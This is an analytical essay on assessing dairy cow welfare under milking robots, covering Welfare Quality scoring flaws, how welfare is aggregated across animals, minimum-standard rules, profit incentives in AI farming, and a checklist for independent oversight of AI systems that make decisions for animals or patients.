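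Good scores can still offset very bad ones. De Vries and colleagues describe a herd in which 48% of cows were moderately lame and 29% severely lame. The herd scored only 14 for absence of injuries, but its scores of 65 for absence of disease and 52 for absence of painful procedures raised its good health score to 26.

Changing the weights could change this herd's rating. Suppose it scored 60, 60 and 40 on the other three principles. With a score of 26 for good health, it is rated "enhanced", although more than three-quarters of its cows are lame. If the experts had put 90% of the weight on injuries and 5% on each of the other two criteria, its good health score would be about 18 and its rating would be "acceptable".

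Sandøe and colleagues found that this happens in practice in Denmark. They assessed 44 farms, 17 of them with robots, and asked animal welfare experts how acceptable various levels of lameness were. On four farms, 15 to 40% of cows were mildly lame and more than 15% were severely lame. The average expert would almost certainly have called this clearly unacceptable, but three of the four farms were rated "enhanced".

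The network that maintains Welfare Quality has accepted part of the criticism. Lardy, Botreau and colleagues (2023) report in *Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows* that, under the original rules, a farm with mastitis in half its cows but no other disease still scored 64.5 for absence of disease. Their revision uses only the three worst disease scores and gives by far the most weight to the lowest, so scores of 10, 50 and 90 now combine to about 28. The revised ratings matched experts' opinions slightly better than the original ratings did in one set of 44 farms, though this could be chance, and no better in another set of 60.

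Missing data are a more basic problem. In *Implementing Welfare Quality® in UK assurance schemes* (Heath, Lin and colleagues, 2014), seven professional assessors visited 92 farms but collected enough data to rate only 7% of them. Some assessors still disagreed too much on several measures at their third training session. Heath and colleagues concluded that the Welfare Quality protocol is useful for choosing measures but unsuitable for certifying farms.

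### Adding up across animals

Even with better weights, assessors must still decide how to add up welfare across animals. Sandøe, Corr and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating animal welfare indicators*, point out that Welfare Quality combines measures without working out how each cow is doing. If one farm's problems all fall on 10% of its cows and another's are spread evenly across 30%, the two farms can get the same rating, although the affected cows on the first farm suffer more intensely.

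They illustrate the moral question with a group of about 30 piglets. Docking, which removes part of the tail, hurts every piglet but makes tail bites from other pigs less likely, and a bite hurts far more than docking. Suppose docking lowers a pig's welfare by 1 unit, a bite lowers it by 10, and docking reduces the number of bitten pigs from two to one. A group of 30 then loses 20 units without docking and 40 with it, 30 from the docking and 10 from the remaining bite.

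A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would leave the tails alone. The philosopher John Rawls held that we should do the most for the worst-off. He was writing only about people, but his principle, if applied to pigs, supports docking because one fewer pig gets bitten. Derek Parfit's priority view counts every individual but gives extra weight to those who are worse off. One way to do this is to square each pig's loss before adding. The total loss is then 200 without docking and 150 with it (29 × 1² + 11²), which favors docking.

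An average can get worse while severe suffering becomes rarer. Sandøe and colleagues cite surveys of how well Danish meat chickens walked, scored from 0 (perfectly) to 5 (not at all). Between 1998/99 and 2011, the share of birds scoring 3 or more fell from 30% to 4%, largely because of breeding. But birds that walked perfectly also nearly disappeared, and the average score rose from 1.66 to 1.91. Many birds scoring 3 or more walk normally after a painkiller, which suggests they were in pain, whereas the imperfect gait of a bird scoring 2 does not affect its ability to move. The later flocks were probably better off, despite the worse average.

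### The evidence on the milking robot

The table below compares the robot with a parlour in similar housing. The last column shows which way each kind of evidence is likely to err.

| Evidence | Direction | Strength | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice tests | Unclear: cows wanted feed more than milking | Weak | Against the robot, because the machine was an early one |
| Visits | Slightly for: most cows come without herding | Weak | For the robot, because feed, gates and culling raise the count |
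| Udder health | Slightly against: more high cell counts after the switch | Moderate | Unclear: general trends may inflate the rise, but culled cows are missing |
| Lameness | No clear difference | Weak | Unclear: floors, beds and footbaths often change too |
| Stress | No clear difference | Moderate for severe stress, weak for mild stress | Towards no difference, because groups are small |
| Farmer report | For: cows seem calmer | Weak | For the robot, because farmers have paid for it |

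Suppose an evaluator scores each row +1, 0 or −1. Visits and farmer reports get +1, udder health gets −1, and the other rows get 0. With equal weights the total is +0.17, so the robot wins. Another evaluator gives every row the same score but assigns udder health 40% of the weight, lameness 25%, stress 20% and the other three rows 5% each. The total is then −0.30, so the robot loses.

A total like this also counts calmness twice, because farmers who say their cows are calmer are describing much the same thing as the stress tests measure. The weights mix up how much an outcome matters with how good the evidence is. Lameness matters a great deal to a cow even if the studies of it are poor. It is better to estimate each outcome from all the evidence, with a margin of error, before comparing outcomes.

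An evaluator who still needs a single number can try several sets of weights and report whether the conclusion holds under each. *Advancing the quantitative characterization of farm animal welfare* uses three sets because researchers do not agree on one.

### Minimums instead of weights

An evaluator can avoid weighting the outcomes by setting a minimum standard for each one and requiring the system to meet them all. Each outcome needs one minimum for the herd and another for the worst-off cows, so that a good average cannot hide a few cows in a bad state. The limits below are invented. A real evaluator should agree on them with vets and other interested people before anyone sees the results.

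| Outcome | Limit for the herd | Limit for the worst-off cows | Existing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lameness | 10% of cows lame | No cow lame for two weeks without treatment | German farms (robot and parlour): about 7%. West Sussex robot herd: 49%. No results for the worst-off |
| Udder health | 15% of cows with a cell count of 400,000 or more | No cow at that level for three months | German robot farms: 14.4%. No results for the worst-off |
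| Waiting for the robot | 2 hours a day on average | No cow above 3 hours a day | One free-traffic barn: 1.5 hours on average, but up to 5 for some cows |

The German farms meet both herd limits on average, and the West Sussex herd fails on lameness. The free-traffic barn passes on average waiting time but fails on the waiting times of its worst-off cows. None of these studies shows a robot herd meeting every limit, mainly because they do not report how long individual cows stayed ill. A missing result should not count as a pass, because a farm could then pass by not collecting the data.

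Minimums for the worst-off matter especially with milking robots. *Unlocking insights* points out that a lame cow may go late to the robot, which can harm her udder and reduce how much she eats. Lameness alone could therefore put her below several minimums.

This rule has weaknesses too. Had the udder limit been 14%, the German robot farms would have failed with 14.4% and the conventional farms would have passed with 13.2%, even though the difference could be due to chance. Evaluators should therefore require the whole margin of error to fall within the limit, and call the result undecided if it does not. They should also report changes, because a herd that cuts lameness from 49% to 20% still fails but is much better off.

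Choosing the limits also requires a moral judgement. Welfare Quality's designers considered a similar rule, in which a farm had to reach a rating's threshold on every principle. They rejected it as unrealistic because half the farms they had visited would have been rated below "acceptable" and the other half no higher than "acceptable". But those ratings may have been right. An assessment should test whether only a minority of commercial farms have unacceptable welfare, which Sandøe and colleagues argue the designers seem to have assumed.

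If a robot and a parlour both fail on lameness, the farmer probably needs better floors or foot care more than a different milking machine. If both meet every minimum, the rule does not rank them, and the farmer can reasonably choose the one that saves more work.

### Keeping the farmer's benefits separate

Robots save farmers time and physical strain, but an evaluator should report these benefits separately from any benefits to the cow. When a vet operates on a dog's injured knee, the same dog goes through the operation and gets the better knee. But if a single score lets a farmer's shorter day offset a cow's sore foot, the cow is harmed while the farmer benefits.

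The farmer's interests still count when they are reported separately from the cows'. An exhausted farmer has a strong claim to relief, and a decision-maker may conclude that it justifies a small loss for the cows. Separate results let everyone see that trade. Workers who lose their jobs to a robot also need their own entry. The cows may benefit from some of the farmer's gains, for instance if a rested farmer notices illness sooner, but that benefit should already appear in the cows' health records.

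### Whether healthy cows pay

In *The dangers of AI farming*, the philosophers Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch argue that business and welfare goals often diverge when farms use AI. A farm can set its sensors to catch nearly every case of a disease that costs it a lot of money and miss most cases of one that costs it little. They give the example of a company that finds it unprofitable to treat broken keel bones (breastbones) in hens. The company could truthfully advertise a state-of-the-art system for detecting them while setting the sensitivity so low that it treats only the most severe cases.

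The usual reply from the industry's side is that sick animals lose money, so a system that raises profit will also protect welfare. For some problems this is true. *Association between Milk Electrical Conductivity Biomarkers with Lameness in Dairy Cows* reports that lame cows give about 20% less milk and go longer between calvings. The reply is weaker for other outcomes that matter to cows:

| Outcome | Effect on the farm's profit | Do profit and welfare agree? |
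|---|---|---|
| Severe lameness | Less milk and fewer calves | Mostly, though culling may cost less than treatment |
| Clinical mastitis | Lost milk and treatment costs | Mostly |
| Mildly sore foot in a cow that still milks well | Small at first | Only if early treatment prevents a costlier case |
| Long waits for timid cows | More cows per robot spread its cost | Often not |
| Access to pasture | Grazing cows may visit the robot less | Often not |
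| Healthy cow that never adapts to the robot | Fetching her takes paid time | No, if replacing her is cheaper |

Herd records give the reply little support. Milk production did not differ between the rating classes in the Dutch study by de Vries and colleagues, but this is weak evidence because drinkers had so much influence on the ratings. The West Sussex herd is a clearer case, since its milk yield rose while nearly half the cows were lame.

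Defenders could answer that farmers lose money on lameness because they miss it, so better detection would help both farmers and cows. Evaluators can test this by checking whether staff treat the cows that the system flags. Suppose staff treat 90% of cows flagged for clinical mastitis within two days but only 30% of those flagged for mild lameness. The farm knows about the lame cows but leaves most untreated, so detection was not the main obstacle. Evaluators also have to record the alert threshold, because raising it reduces the number of untreated alerts without reducing the number of lame cows.

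### Whether monitoring makes intensive farming last longer

A system can help every animal it monitors and still leave animals worse off on average. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch point out that farms with stacked cages stand to gain most from automated checks, because inspecting the cages by hand is slow and can be dangerous. Suppose half of all chickens live in cages and have a welfare score of 20, and half live free-range and have a score of 60, for an average of 40. If monitoring raises the caged birds' score to 30 but makes cages so profitable that they come to hold 80% of the birds, the average falls to 36.

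Sentient Media's *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* reports similar worries about automated pain detection. The ethicist Leonie Bossert and her co-author argue that people already know many of the causes of farm animals' pain, such as poor housing and handling, and should put resources into preventing them. Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University, adds that producers could use the technology to market factory farming as animal-friendly. Suresh Raja, who develops such systems, replies that the systems can detect subtle signs of pain in a shed of tens of thousands of chickens, where all the birds look the same to people.

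Both sides could be right, because Raja is talking about the birds now in the shed, while the critics are talking about how many such sheds there will be. *AI can help animal advocacy more than it can help industrial*, a forum essay, argues that intensive farms will gain only marginally from AI because space, feed and energy limit them. But even a marginal gain could shift production towards cages if farms that use cages gain more than other farms.

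Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch do not think a ban on AI in farming would be enforceable, because ordinary farm computers will gradually include it. They propose instead that farms must not use advances in AI as a reason to keep animals at higher densities, and that AI must not drive a shift towards cages. They would mostly accept the same AI monitoring in an animal sanctuary with no commercial aims, so they object to what farms use it for.

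The equivalent worry about milking robots is that they make it easier to keep larger herds indoors. Researchers cannot test this by studying one barn. They would need to compare changes in herd size and grazing between regions where robots spread quickly and regions where they spread slowly.

### A checklist for systems that act for a silent party

An AI system that makes decisions for cows, infants or patients who have lost speech should meet five conditions:

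1. Someone has fixed the standard in advance. It should state the minimum for each outcome, the comparator, and what the measures cannot detect. *Using expert elicitation to abridge the Welfare Quality® protocol* (2021) recommends a disclaimer of that last kind for its own shortened index. Any later change should be visible, as in the dairy standards of the animal charity RSPCA (2026), which label each new or revised requirement.

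2. People who do not work for the seller or the operator measure the outcomes. They should examine a random sample of individuals before they see the system's own scores, and two of them should score some of the same individuals to show how well they agree. The operator should publish what problems the system detected and what staff did about them, as Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch propose.

3. The results cover each individual. They should include those who died, left or never adapted, and should show how long each one's problems lasted. The worst-off need their own entry beside the average.

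4. A named person can object on the individual's behalf. This person needs access to the records, the authority to stop or override the system, and no financial stake in keeping it running. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch want farmers to keep the decisions they make now, which would preserve some human control. But a farmer also has money at stake, so an independent vet should be able to object too. For a patient, it could be a relative or an advocate from outside the hospital.

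5. The operator has agreed when to withdraw the system. For example, a farm might stop using a robot if its herd falls below any minimum at two inspections in a row. It also needs another way to milk, so it should keep the old parlour working until the robot has passed its first inspections. Likewise, a nursing home that uses an app to score pain needs staff who can still assess a resident without it.
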